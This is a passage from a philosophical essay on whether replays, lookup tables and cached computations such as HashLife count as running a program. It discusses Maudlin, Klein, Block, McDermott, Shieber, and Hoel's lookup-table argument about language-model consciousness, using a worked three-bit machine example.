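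Mallah makes a similar concession for what he calls a "derail-able" computation, such as one on a computer with a fuse that would blow in certain states. He thinks such a computation could be close enough to the complete one to give the same experience. But he warns against extending this to trivial computations, so a jammed Olympia, whose arm can only go through one sequence, wouldn't qualify.

A playback fails Klein's test because each lamp responds to the device reading the file, not to the other lamps. A driven replay also fails. The original gates keep all their dispositions, but the controller overrides the gates, so the replay doesn't exercise the dispositions that matter. A computer with a silent monitor passes because its own gates produce every state.

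The main difficulty is saying which dispositions a run has exercised. A component that outputs 1 when its inputs are 1 and 1 could be an AND gate or an OR gate. It could also be a device that ignores its inputs and always outputs 1, which is in effect a very small playback. To exclude that device, Klein has to say that a real gate outputs 1 *because of* its inputs, which seems to mean that some other inputs would have produced a different output. Klein's account therefore depends on an unused capacity again, although the capacity now belongs to a component that is active in the run.

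Someone could then repeat Maudlin's construction inside the gate. A part that always gives 1 would produce the output, and idle parts would take over if the inputs changed. Klein's account can exclude this too, by looking at the parts inside the gate, but it can't exclude all unused structure, because even an ordinary gate contains transistors that are off for a given input. At some level, a component has to respond to its inputs because of what it is made of, with no separate mechanism for the responses it doesn't make.

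A system's dispositions also don't determine what its outputs mean. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* describes a gate that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. The gate has the same dispositions whether we treat 5 volts as 1, which makes it an AND gate, or as 0, which makes it an OR gate.

Maudlin's own conclusion is close to Klein's account. Maudlin required, as a condition on experience, that the activity itself support the program's counterfactuals, and Klein builds much the same requirement into the definition of implementation. They disagree mainly about whether the resulting theory is still computational. Maudlin counts a slack chain as carrying information, so he regards any demand for active causes as a departure from computationalism.

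### A film projected onto a working machine

Muhlestein (2013), in *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, asks whether unused capacities can be relevant to consciousness. Every component keeps working in his example, unlike in Olympia, where the arm replaces them. A computer emulates the brain of a volunteer called Woody. The computer is a grid of cells that follow the rules of the Game of Life, and each cell has a lamp, a logic unit and detectors for light from its eight neighbours. Any random numbers come from a stored table, so the emulation goes through the same states whenever it starts from the same point with the same inputs. When the experimenters ask Woody whether he is conscious and can smell anything, he answers that he is conscious and smells a rose.

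The experimenters film the lamps during this exchange. Then they reset the grid and run it again while projecting the film onto it, so that each recorded light falls on the lamp it came from. Some of the projected light scatters into the detectors of neighbouring lamps, so they would still detect light if a lamp failed to light when the film showed it lit. The grid can therefore no longer respond properly to different inputs, although every logic unit receives its usual signals and works normally.

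Muhlestein also keeps the total brightness the same. Without the projector, each lamp gives four times the light that a neighbour's detector needs. With the projector on, the lamp gives twice what the detector needs and the film supplies the rest.

Muhlestein then adds a device that would switch the projector off if the inputs changed. This restores the grid's ability to respond to other inputs, although the device does nothing during the run. The experimenters could also restore this ability by promising to switch the projector off before they asked anything new. If consciousness requires it, Woody's consciousness depends on how reliably the experimenters keep their promises.

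Computationalists might reply that the grid with the projector is physically different from the grid without it. Muhlestein gives Chrisley's talk *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (2006) as an example. But two grids also differ physically if one has a slower clock or brighter lamps, and computationalists don't think those differences matter. Muhlestein therefore asks for a difference that affects the processes underlying the computation. He also asks how the grid could detect that it had lost its sensitivity to other inputs. The first demand is fair, because experience is supposed to depend on the difference. The second is too strong, since a bridge can be too weak to carry a lorry without detecting that it is.

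The projector supplies some of the light, so it isn't quite like a silent monitor. We can reproduce this effect on the three-bit machine by letting each gate read a bit as 1 if either the circuit or the recording has a 1 there. At the second step, the recording has 111, so the gates produce 011 whatever state the circuits are in. At the fourth step, the recording has 000 and adds nothing, so the gates follow the rule from every state. Across the four steps and the eight possible states at each, the gates follow the rule in 14 of 32 cases.

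Mallah's way of dealing with the silent monitor doesn't work here. Holding the monitor's corrections at zero left the original rule in force, but holding the projected light at its actual level doesn't. Still, this isn't a forced replay, because each light signal has two causes, the lamp and the projector, and either would have been enough. If someone switched off the projector, the run would continue as before.

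Muhlestein argues that computationalists have no good response to the projector. If they say it ends Woody's consciousness, they can't explain how, and if they say it doesn't, they give up the requirement that excluded rocks and Olympia's arm. He concludes that we should reject computationalism. But Klein's dispositional account suggests a way to avoid both problems. With the projector on, the logic units still respond to the signals they receive, whereas the arm never responds to the bits. Someone can therefore say that Woody's run continues without saying the same of the arm.

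The answer is less clear in Muhlestein's other versions. In one, some of the lamps no longer work, and in another, some cells have no power. In both, the film supplies the missing signals. The grid becomes more like a playback as the film replaces more cells.

Muhlestein also responds to the comparison between consciousness and multiplication. He imagines people who believe that multiplying 6 by 7 produces an extra phenomenon as well as the answer 42. They couldn't tell whether a recording of the calculation also produces this phenomenon just by seeing that it gives 42. Consciousness might be an extra phenomenon of this kind. If so, showing that multiplication depends on unused capacities doesn't show that consciousness does.

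### Verdicts on four devices

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* treats the debate as unsettled. It sorts objections into three degrees of force and places the problem about counterfactuals in the lowest, among objections that challenge computational functionalism without directly ruling out consciousness in digital machines. Olympia gives little reason to doubt a computer whose working circuits calculate each state from the one before, because such a computer satisfies both the causal accounts and the counterfactual condition.

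The accounts disagree about stranger machines. The table applies each account to the working three-bit machine, Olympia's arm alone, the complete Olympia, and Olympia with metal plates that would jam the copies.

| Account | Working machine | Arm alone | Olympia | Olympia with plates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallah: the whole system would follow the rule from other states | Run | Not a run | Run | Not a run |
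| Standish: the copies run in other branches | Run | Not a run | Run | Not a run |
| Hardcastle: a calculation needs less than a program does | Run | Calculation only | Run | Calculation only |
| Barnes: the input actively causes the activity | Run | Not a run | Not a run | Not a run |
| *Olympia and Other O-Machines*: the basic operations are the same | Run | O-machine | O-machine | O-machine |
| Klein in 2008: the run exercises the right dispositions | Run | Not a run | Not a run | Not a run |

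If the program produces a toothache, Hardcastle has to attribute a toothache to all four devices. Mallah and Standish have to say that the plates can end the toothache. Barnes and Klein avoid both results because they exclude Olympia with or without the plates.

The choice also affects how many instances there are. If one of each device stood in a room, there would be two runs of the program under Mallah's condition and one under Klein's dispositional account. Learning more about what had happened in the room would not settle which count is right.

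## Lookup tables that give the same answers

A recording holds the states of a single run and doesn't show what would happen from a different starting state. A lookup table has an entry for every input, so it would have given the right output whatever the input had been. It therefore meets the counterfactual condition for outputs. Whether reading the table counts as running the computation depends on what the entries contain.

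### Two tables for three bits

A *step table* gives the next state for each state. An *answer table* gives the final output for each input and leaves out the states in between. For the three-bit machine, with a run of three steps, the two tables are:

| State | Step table (next state) | Answer table (state after three steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 100 | 100 |
| 010 | 100 | 100 |
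| 011 | 000 | 000 |
| 100 | 010 | 010 |
| 101 | 110 | 011 |
| 110 | 111 | 000 |
| 111 | 011 | 000 |

To build the machine from the step table, a technician stores the eight entries in a memory chip and connects the chip to three cells that hold x, y and z. When the cells hold 110, the chip looks up that entry and the cells change to 111. The chip then looks up 111, and so on to 011 and 000. If someone changes the cells from 111 to 101, the chip looks up 101 and the cells change to 110, as the rule requires.

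This is an ordinary way to build a small machine. Each state causes the next, each bit has its own cell, and the device follows the rule from all eight states. Starting from 110, the chip reads out 111, 011 and 000 in three steps, the same states as in a recording of the run. But here the current state selects each entry, whereas in a playback a counter does.

The chip has no XOR gate or AND gate. In a machine made of gates, a faulty AND gate that always gave 0 would change the states that follow 110 and 111. The technician would have to edit two entries in the chip to get the same effect. So the two devices perform different computations at the level of gates, although both run the three-bit machine, which we defined by its states and its rule.

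With the answer table, someone enters 110 and the device returns 000. The device never goes through the states 111 and 011, so nobody can change the second state to see what follows. They can change only the input, and the output is right for every input. Someone who thinks of a computation as a way of getting from inputs to outputs may be content with this, as most of us are with a calculator that looks up products in memory. But if a run is a pass through the states of a computation, the answer table gives the result without a run.

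The missing states also make it unclear which run the table would be an instance of. One other rule has the same answer table. It sends 101 to 111, 111 to 110 and 110 to 011, and otherwise agrees with the original. From 110, a machine with that rule goes to 011, then 000, then 000 again, so it never enters 111. A recording of the run from 110 is consistent with far more rules than the answer table is, but it includes the states that the table lacks.

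The same chip can be a step table for one computation and an answer table for another. Suppose the technician feeds the answer table's output back in as its next input. Starting from 101, the device goes to 011 and then to 000. This sequence is a genuine run of a machine that does in one step what the three-bit machine does in three.

### A table of conversations

The best-known lookup table in philosophy is a table of conversations designed to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The idea goes back at least to a 1956 preface by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, which Shieber (2007) quotes in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. They pointed out that a machine could in principle have "a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses" to everything anyone might put to it. Such a machine would satisfy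 Turing's definition of thinking, but not our ordinary idea of it.

The philosopher Ned Block developed this into a full argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). The argument is about intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, and not about consciousness. Block argues against the view that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to a series of remarks, "whatever they may be". That last phrase adds a counterfactual condition, since an intelligent being must also have sensible replies to remarks that nobody makes. Block speaks of a capacity because someone who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid is still intelligent.

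People can type only a finite number of conversations in an hour. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every such conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by working out what an imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types that conversation's second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with the three sentences typed so far and types the fourth. Another version stores the conversations as a tree, so that each shared beginning appears only once.

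The machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge might type, so it has the capacity that was supposed to be intelligence. But Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block concludes that the capacity isn't enough, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a view he calls psychologism.

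Someone could reject the claim about the toaster, so Block supports it with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but this is not evidence that Jones is intelligent. A two-way radio also produces intelligent replies without being intelligent. Block notes that the machine, unlike the radio, has the capacity to reply. The person at the other end of the radio hears the questions, while the machine's programmers never receive anything the judge types.

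Block would count Martians as intelligent even if they processed information quite differently from humans. He objects only that the table's processing isn't rich enough, and admits that he can't define the richness it lacks. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour instead of its internal processes.

If Block is right, no test of only questions and answers could distinguish the table from Aunt Bertha within the hour. The same limit applies to identifying a computation. A technician who tries all eight starting states on the three-bit machine and on its answer table will get the same eight results. To tell them apart, the technician has to look at what happens between input and output.

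Block's table is a step table in one respect. Its state between remarks is the conversation so far, and each new remark moves it to a new state from which it would respond differently. It is therefore a run of a machine whose states are conversations. But suppose a program that models Aunt Bertha takes a million steps to work out each reply. The table performs none of those steps, so relative to that program it is an answer table.

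The conversation table, like Chalmers's device with an input memory, could count as an instance of Aunt Bertha's program if we looked at it only between remarks and ignored the structure of her states. But the program might store her mood in one place and her husband's name in another, and use each separately. The table's only state is its place in the conversation, and someone would have to work out her mood and her husband's name from that.

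### Turning a program into a table

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) argues that we can't just assume the table is mindless. He insists that it must be exhaustive. If the judge says, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that," a programmer could save an enormous number of entries by storing the name and inserting it wherever a reply needs it. But such shortcuts begin to turn the table into an ordinary program, and finding enough of them would take serious research. McDermott also assumes that some program might accurately model a person's thinking, leaving aside conscious experience.

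Suppose there is such a program for Aunt Bertha. It reads a remark, works out a reply using its store of beliefs, updates the store and waits for the next remark. McDermott shows how a compiler, a program that translates and optimises other programs, could turn this one into a table:

1. The compiler adds a separate branch for every remark the judge could make.
2. Within a branch, the remark and the stored beliefs are already fixed, so the compiler works out the reply in advance. It replaces all the reasoning with an instruction to print that reply.
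3. The compiler does the same for every possible second remark, then every third, until the hour is used up.

The result is a huge list of if-statements that does the same job as Block's table. The store of beliefs is gone, because the compiler has already written every effect those beliefs could have on the conversation into the branches. The list also reproduces pauses by giving the time at which to type each character of a reply, since Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

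None of these changes affects what the judge sees, and compilers routinely make smaller changes of the same kind. McDermott asks at what point the program would stop being intelligent and finds no plausible answer. He concludes that if the original program had mental states, so does the table. In that case, Block hasn't shown that a program without mental states could pass the Turing test.

On the three-bit machine, the same procedure starts with a program that applies the rule three times. In the branch for 110, the compiler works out 111, then 011, then 000, and leaves only the instruction "output 000". Running the original branch produced the intermediate states 111 and 011. Running the compiled branch gives the same output without producing them, because the compiler already went through them once while preparing the branch.

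So even if McDermott is right that there is no obvious point at which intelligence stops, we can say when each intermediate state disappears. A functionalist who counts mental states among them can also resist the conclusion about minds. McDermott quotes an objection from the philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson that the table's earlier states play the wrong kind of role in causing its later ones. McDermott replies that the roles differ only in detail. But a belief about the judge's name can combine with other beliefs to affect a reply, and nothing in the table combines with anything else.

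McDermott gives a better argument against dismissing a device just because we can diagram its behavior. Any computer that runs for only an hour passes through a limited number of states, so we could draw all its possible conversations as a tree. The tree would show which reply follows which remark, but not how the computer produces each reply. The computer might still produce its replies by storing facts and reasoning about them.

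McDermott also rejects a comparison between the table and a person who can give square roots only by looking them up. Computers look up instructions in tables at several levels and still run programs. The step table is a good example, since its memory chip only looks things up, yet the device goes through every state of the three-bit machine. An answer table uses the same kind of chip but doesn't go through that sequence of states, and McDermott's point about looking things up doesn't change that.

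### The size of the table

Block's table for an hour-long conversation would be enormous. He supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that a conversation has a hundred sentences, which makes 10^1500 strings. McDermott allows longer remarks and estimates that the judge could choose from about 10^367 at each turn. With fifty turns in an hour, the number of points in the tree of possible conversations has more than 17,000 digits. A few kilobytes could record which point a conversation had reached. Almost all the storage would hold instructions for what to do next at the other points.

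Far smaller computations have the same problem. A 300-bit state holds about as much as 38 typed characters, but a complete table needs an entry for each of the 2^300 possible states, or about 2 × 10^90 entries. If each entry is also a 300-bit state, the table takes up about 6 × 10^92 bits. Shieber cites an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the universe can store about 10^90 bits, not counting any storage that uses gravity. The table would need roughly 600 times as much.

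This is true of step tables as well as answer tables. But a rule over 300 bits can be very easy to apply. For example, a hundred copies of the three-bit machine have 300 bits between them. A single step table for all of them would not fit in the universe, because it would list every combination of their states, even though no machine affects any other. Separate step tables for the hundred machines would have only 800 entries in total.

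Shieber uses these limits to defend the Turing test. He starts with a generous estimate that the universe can store 10^200 bits. A table can cover every conversation only if the number of possible conversations is below this number, which limits each conversation to about 670 bits. English carries roughly one bit per character, so 670 bits is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the limit would still be under five minutes.

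In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also accounts for the time the machine needs to fetch its replies. An entry on the far side of the universe is useless because its signal would take billions of years to arrive. He calculates that the machine could converse for at most about 27 seconds, even if it stored one bit in every Planck volume (around 10^-35 metres across). The limit falls to about 18 seconds if storage depends on surface area instead of volume, as work on quantum gravity suggests. A machine one mile in radius that stored a terabit in each cubic centimetre could converse for less than six seconds.

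But a judge can try only a few conversations, and a small table could contain just those. Shieber therefore adds a statistical argument. Suppose a machine responds sensibly to three-quarters of a thousand randomly chosen series of remarks. The chance that it could handle fewer than half of all possible series is about 1 in 10^27. If the series are long enough, no table that fits in the universe could cover half of them, so the machine must be producing its replies in some more compact way.

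Shieber grants that Block's machine is conceivable. Block says the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. Block also suggests that the table might fit inside a head if matter were infinitely divisible, but Shieber answers that the limit based on surface area would apply however finely matter divides.

Someone could instead change the definition, so that intelligence requires sensible replies without exponentially growing storage. Block thinks this concedes his point, since it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also doubts that the condition is enough, because a computer that simulated all the particles in your body could avoid the exponential growth, and he suggests that it would arguably not be intelligent either. Shieber reports that Block later said this suggestion went too far. Such a simulation would at least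 go through counterparts of the brain's intermediate states, which the table never does.

If a real device can hold a long conversation on any subject, we can therefore tell without opening it that it isn't reading from an exhaustive table, because the table would be too large. But we can't conclude that it is an instance of any particular program, since many compact programs could give the same replies. Size also isn't the reason an answer table fails to be a run, since the table for the three-bit machine needs only 24 bits and still skips 111 and 011.

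### Where the answers came from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argues in the blog post *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) that if a giant lookup table (the "GLUT") gives good answers, we should look for the mind in whatever accounts for them. Even a table that covered only conversations of twenty remarks, each with ten words from an 850-word vocabulary, would need 7.6 × 10^585 entries. Nearly every table of that size is full of nonsense, so one with good answers is very unlikely to come about by chance, and something must explain why its answers are good.

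The obvious explanation for the table's entries is that someone computed them from a detailed specification of a human brain. In that case, the table's remarks about consciousness come from a conscious process, and the table relays them as a mobile phone relays a caller's voice. Yudkowsky adds that the process would have created an unimaginable number of people, most of them driven mad by inputs that made no sense.

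Suppose instead that someone generated tables at random and picked out a good one. Yudkowsky replies that whatever recognised the good table was probably conscious. If a philosopher insists that the choice was pure luck, the philosopher has selected the table by specifying it, and when we imagine the table's answers, we supply them ourselves.

This does not make the table conscious. Yudkowsky says that if someone drew such a table by chance, it wouldn't be conscious. He claims that talk about consciousness can generally be traced back to consciousness somewhere, though not always in the thing doing the talking.

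One objection to using a table's origin to show that reading it is itself a run is that the table's creation is in the past. Two identical tables work the same way today even if a brain simulation produced one and an accident produced the other. Block makes a similar point about intelligence in a note, where he says that a table produced by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent as one written by clever people, because the processing is so simple in both cases. The scratched film in the discussion of Marchal's argument led to the same conclusion about playback.

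To fill the answer table for the three-bit machine by computation, the technician starts the machine from each of its eight states and lets it take three steps, which makes eight runs. Reading the entry for 110 a thousand times afterwards adds no more runs. To fill a step table, by contrast, the technician applies the rule only once from each state, and every later pass through the states is a new run. A step table would work just as well if someone had filled its 24 bits correctly by tossing a coin, which would happen about once in 17 million attempts.

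McDermott relies on a table's origin for a different purpose, which is to rule out tables that people made by acting out conversations. He thinks the judge would really be talking to the actors. His argument starts with an actor who answers the judge live, which is plainly cheating. Next, a huge team of actors prepares a reply to every possible next remark, and the machine plays the one that fits. The actors then stay two remarks ahead, then three, until they have prepared the whole conversation. McDermott sees no point at which the judge stops talking to them.

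But the actors' relation to the judge changes at the first of these steps. When an actor answers live, the judge's remark affects what the actor thinks, but when the actors prepare their replies one remark ahead, the judge's next remark affects only which reply the machine plays. With each further step, the actors know less of what the judge has said, and by the end they know none of it. McDermott is right that the intelligence was theirs, since they thought up every reply, but it doesn't follow that any of them is thinking during the test.

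### Replacing a language model with a table

A chatbot's language model takes a piece of text and calculates how likely each word or part of a word is to come next. Unless the model is trained further, the same text always leads to the same probabilities. So in principle, a table with an entry for every possible text could replace the model. Like Block's table, it would look up the whole conversation so far.

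In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2025) uses this replacement to argue that such models are not conscious. He begins with how scientists test a theory of consciousness. They use it to predict what a system experiences from what goes on inside it, then compare the prediction with what they infer from the system's reports and behaviour. If the two keep disagreeing, the theory is false.

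Suppose the scientists replace the system with one that has the same inputs and outputs but works differently. They will infer the same experiences as before. If the theory's predictions change, they no longer match those inferences, and Hoel counts the theory as refuted before anyone does an experiment. If its predictions could never change under such a swap, they depend only on inputs and outputs, so no experiment could refute the theory. Hoel calls such a theory trivial. He assumes trivial theories are false, since otherwise there would be no informative science of consciousness.

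Hoel considers the lookup table the clearest case of a system that isn't conscious. It has no dynamics, no memory and no flow of information between parts, so a theory on which it is conscious could be based only on its inputs and outputs, and would be trivial. He then connects the table to a language model through a neural network with a single layer of units between input and output. Such a network can approximate the model as closely as anyone likes, and a table can reproduce what the network does.

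Someone who thinks the model is conscious therefore has to name a feature that it has and the table lacks, such as its many layers. But every system in the chain gives the same outputs, so a theory based on that feature would predict different experiences where scientists would infer the same one. Hoel concludes that such a theory would be refuted too, leaving no acceptable theory on which the model is conscious. He thinks the argument need not apply to humans, because they keep learning, and that theories based on continual learning can be both testable and informative. Block's larger claim would make this exception harder to defend. He thought a table of every possible history of stimuli could give a robot all of a person's behavioural capacities for a fixed length of time, and those capacities would have to include learning.

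Hoel's argument concerns consciousness, and it doesn't work for instances of a computation. The three-bit machine's gates and its answer table give the same outputs, but only the gates go through the state 111. The matching outputs don't refute an account of implementation that treats the two differently, because we can look inside and check whether 111 occurs. Hoel's argument depends on the fact that nobody can check for experience in the same way.

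We can question whether scientists should infer the same conscious experience from the same outputs. A cry of pain is usually good evidence of pain, but not if we know it came from a loudspeaker playing a recording. We might also stop treating a report as evidence if we learned that it came from a table. Hoel keeps the inference independent of any theory about a system's workings so that it can serve as a neutral test. His opponents can reply that reports are evidence only when combined with assumptions about how a system produced them.

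Julian D'Costa objects to the table itself in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, his June 2026 reply to Hoel. He grants that swapping in a table is easy for small functions. To multiply single digits, an engineer can build either a 100-cell memory with about 3,000 transistors or an add-and-shift circuit with about 1,500. Both fit in a pocket calculator, and nobody could tell them apart by their answers.

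D'Costa then considers Pythia-12b, a fairly small language model that takes up about 40 gigabytes. It can read up to 2,048 tokens, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of 50,688. A table of its outputs for every possible input would need about 1.8 × 10^9641 bytes. Data centres covering every planet in the galaxy would fall short by a factor of about 10^9599.

D'Costa argues that an abstract table has no behaviour. Only a physical device that reads the table can answer questions, and nobody could ever build one for this table. There would be no reports to infer anything from, so Hoel has nothing to compare with the model. If we see a system behave like a modern language model, we can conclude that it has substantial internal structure.

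In a comment under the post, a writer who is evidently Hoel replies that his argument never required anyone to build the table. He says that if physicists could define a machine that would refute general relativity, it would be strange to keep the theory because the machine was too big to make. He adds that the table is only the simplest in a series of substitutes, and that the single-layer network or the shortest program with the same outputs could replace it in the argument. However, the network may not be much smaller than the table. Hoel's own way of turning a table into such a network uses one unit for every possible input, and he doesn't show how much smaller the network could be.

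D'Costa's conclusion is also weaker than his title suggests. He shows that a device with a language model's abilities can't be just a lookup table, as Shieber argued about the Turing test. But a device can have a lot of internal structure without being conscious or going through the same states as the model it imitates.

His objection also doesn't apply to short texts. Pythia's vocabulary allows about 1.3 × 10^14 texts of three tokens. Storing the most likely next token for each would take about 260 terabytes, which a data centre could easily hold. The table and the model would give the same token for any of these texts, but only the model would calculate it layer by layer.

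## Re-runs that reuse stored results

Most software calculates some results and looks up others. A program that uses *memoization* saves each result the first time it calculates it, then reads the saved result when the same inputs recur. Programmers call the store a cache, and finding the needed result there a cache hit. A memoized program is hard to classify because, unlike a playback, it starts again and responds to its inputs, but it may repeat little of the original work.

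Storing results can greatly reduce the work even within one run. The standard example is the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Tomas Rokicki uses it in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. A program that applies this definition directly needs 832,039 additions to find the thirtieth number, because it repeatedly recalculates the earlier ones. With a cache, it needs 28.

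The idea of reusing stored results comes from Michie (1968), in *"Memo" Functions and Machine Learning*. According to Popplestone's (1998) summary of the paper, Michie wanted every function in a program to have a "rule part", which calculates, and a "rote part", which is a table. Michie held that a function is not identical to either part, so the machine can use whichever is more convenient. This is true of functions, which only pair inputs with outputs, but a computation, as defined here, also has intermediate states, which a cache hit can skip.

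### A step, a jump and a whole run

Suppose the three-bit machine checks a cache before every step and uses its gates only when it finds nothing there. If it finds an entry, what happens depends on what the cache holds.

The cache might hold single steps. After one ordinary run from 110, it contains the successors of 110, 111 and 011. On the next run from 110, the machine reads all three and doesn't use the gates, but each state still determines which entry the machine reads. If someone changes the state from 111 to 101, the machine finds no entry for 101, so the gates calculate its successor, 110. The cache is a step table that the machine fills in as it runs, and the second pass is another run. But the gates may no longer matter. The AND gate should output 1 only in states 110 and 111, and both are now in the cache. If the gate later got stuck at 0, the machine would still follow its rule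 from all eight states.

The cache might instead record that 110 leads to 000 three steps later. If the machine starts from 110, it then goes straight to 000. If it starts from 101, the gates calculate 110 and the cache supplies 000, so one request can include both calculated and skipped steps.

Or the cache might hold the whole list 110, 111, 011, 000, filed under its starting state. When someone enters 110, the machine finds the list and shows the states in order.

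| Cache contents | States from 110 | Next state if someone changes 111 to 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 110, 111, 011, 000 | 110 |
| Single steps | 110, 111, 011, 000 | 110 |
| Three-step jump | 110, 000 | 111 never occurs |
| Whole run | 110, 111, 011, 000 | 011 |

The jump's result depends on the starting state, but the jump skips the states in between. The stored run includes all of those states, but they don't depend on one another, so it is a playback that the input selects. Neither is a new run from 110. We therefore can't tell from a cache hit whether a program ran again.

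### HashLife

The best-known program that relies on stored jumps simulates Conway's Game of Life. In Life, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its neighbours, so the contents of an 8×8 square determine what its central 4×4 square will contain two steps later.

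Gosper (1984), in *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces*, used this fact in an algorithm now called HashLife:

1. The program stores each square of the grid as references to its four quarters. Squares with the same contents share one record, wherever and whenever they occur. An empty grid 2^32 cells wide needs only 33 records.
2. For a 4×4 square, the program applies the rule of Life to the four central cells and saves the result, which is one step ahead.
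3. For an 8×8 square, the program finds the futures of nine overlapping 4×4 squares. These give the central 6×6 area one step ahead. It regroups that area into four overlapping 4×4 squares and finds their futures too. Together they make up the central 4×4 square two steps ahead, which the program saves with the 8×8 record.
4. It builds the futures of 16×16 squares from those of 8×8 squares in the same way, and so on upwards.

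Doubling a square's width doubles the jump, so a 256×256 square has a stored future 64 steps ahead. Rokicki took less than a second to run a pattern called the breeder for a trillion steps and print the number of live cells, which was over 10^21.

Very little of this work involves applying the rule of Life directly. There are only 65,536 possible 4×4 squares, so if the program never deletes a record, it applies the rule to each of them at most once, however long the simulated world lasts. The rest of the work is looking up stored results and assembling them. Using stored results does no harm at the 4×4 level, because each entry there is a single step.

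HashLife's larger entries skip states. A blinker is a row of three live cells that switches between horizontal and vertical at every step. The first time HashLife processes an 8×8 square with a horizontal blinker in the middle, it computes the vertical blinker halfway through. Each later time, it reads the stored result, in which the blinker is horizontal again. The vertical blinker may still be recorded in memory, but HashLife doesn't read that record.

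Gosper doesn't discuss simulated creatures, but the same reasoning applies to one that is a thousand cells wide. The procedure creates squares 1,024 cells wide only at every 256th step. At most other steps, no single record holds the whole creature, and the program computes its state only in pieces, at different times. When a piece matches an old record, the program also skips that piece's intermediate states. A creature that keeps forming new memories would rarely repeat as a whole, but small patches of its circuitry would repeat constantly.

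Gosper writes that in this algorithm "configurations do not actually evolve", and found the results incomprehensible when they were displayed as they arrived. Time seemed to run at different speeds in different places, and sometimes backwards. A travelling oscillator could vanish and then reappear in several places at once. Gosper instead let the viewer ask for a particular region at a particular time, and the program calculated whatever it needed to show it, so whether a given moment of the creature's life occurs in the machine can depend on whether anyone asks to see it.

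### From a small table to a giant one

Hal Finney (1999), in *RE: Implementation*, a post to an internet discussion group, used this kind of cache to challenge people who think that a program could be conscious but a giant lookup table could not. He took the idea from the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children*. In the example, a cellular automaton is running a conscious program, and a programmer adds small tables to speed it up. When the cells in a patch match an entry, the computer updates the whole patch at once, perhaps skipping many steps. The programmer can keep enlarging the tables until a single one covers the whole automaton for the entire calculation. Finney argued that anyone who thinks consciousness survives the small tables but not the final one has to say where it disappears, and whether it goes gradually or suddenly.

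Marchal (1999) replied the next day that this was a difficult problem for people who tie consciousness to physical events, which Marchal does not do. If a friend turned out to have a lookup table for a brain, Marchal would ask only how big the table was, because its size would determine how long they could stay in touch.

The series is easier to deal with if the question is only which devices run the original computation, because it combines two changes and only one of them removes states. The first change makes the tables wider. A table could cover the whole grid and still give only the next step, and the device would then go through every state of the automaton. The second change makes the jumps longer, which does remove states. With ten-step jumps, the device goes through only every tenth state.

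Whether that matters depends on which computation we mean. The device no longer runs the cellular automaton step by step. But suppose the automaton simulates a brain, and one step of the brain's own computation takes a thousand steps of the automaton. A table that jumps ten automaton steps at a time needn't skip any state of the brain's computation, but one that jumps a million must. This explains why the first tables seem harmless and the last one doesn't, without assuming a mysterious threshold. But it answers Finney's question about consciousness only if we know which computation consciousness depends on and how long its steps are.

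Moravec accepted both ends of the series. A week earlier, Finney had posted that Moravec considered the giant table as conscious as the program that filled it, because the table contains so much information that someone could reconstruct the program from it. Finney wasn't sure this was always possible. The table doesn't record feelings, or answers the program considered and rejected, and some programs might keep a secret through every possible conversation. The three-bit machine supports this doubt, since another rule has the same answer table. Even if someone could reconstruct the program, reading the table wouldn't necessarily run it.

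Finney later defended the table in a different way. *Can Pure Lookup Tables Be Conscious?* (Corbin, 2001) quotes a 2001 message in which Finney pointed out that the index into such a table carries as much information as a brain, and that each change of the index is a real causal step. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the table merely plays something back, but the table still skips the program's states between remarks.

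### Whether a simulation has to run

*Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, by the computer scientist John Regehr, takes the same idea further. Regehr starts with compilers, which can skip the calculation for an empty region of a simulated world. A creature in that world couldn't notice, because a correct compiler leaves the results unchanged. Regehr thinks the creature couldn't notice HashLife either. But if a simulated universe is certain to end in a known final state, the computer could replace the first state with the last in a single step. He calls the difference between this and HashLife "only a matter of degree". So either HashLife isn't a suitable way to simulate such creatures, or nobody needs to run the simulation at all.

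The creature's own observations can't settle this. Suppose the computer skips an afternoon of the creature's life. That evening, the creature has the same memories of the afternoon as it would have had without the skip, because those memories are part of the evening's state. It would report no gap even if the afternoon had never occurred in the machine. Correct results show only that the states the computer reached are correct.

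Regehr also describes Time Warp, a method for simulating a world on several processors without keeping them in step. If one processor runs ahead, it may receive a late message about something that happened earlier in simulated time, and it then goes back to that point and starts again. A creature in the simulation might therefore suffer the same injury twice, or die and come back to life. The difficulty is the reverse of HashLife's, since the computer calculates some events more than once. If each attempt follows the rule from state to state, each is a run of that stretch of the simulation, even if the computer later discards one.

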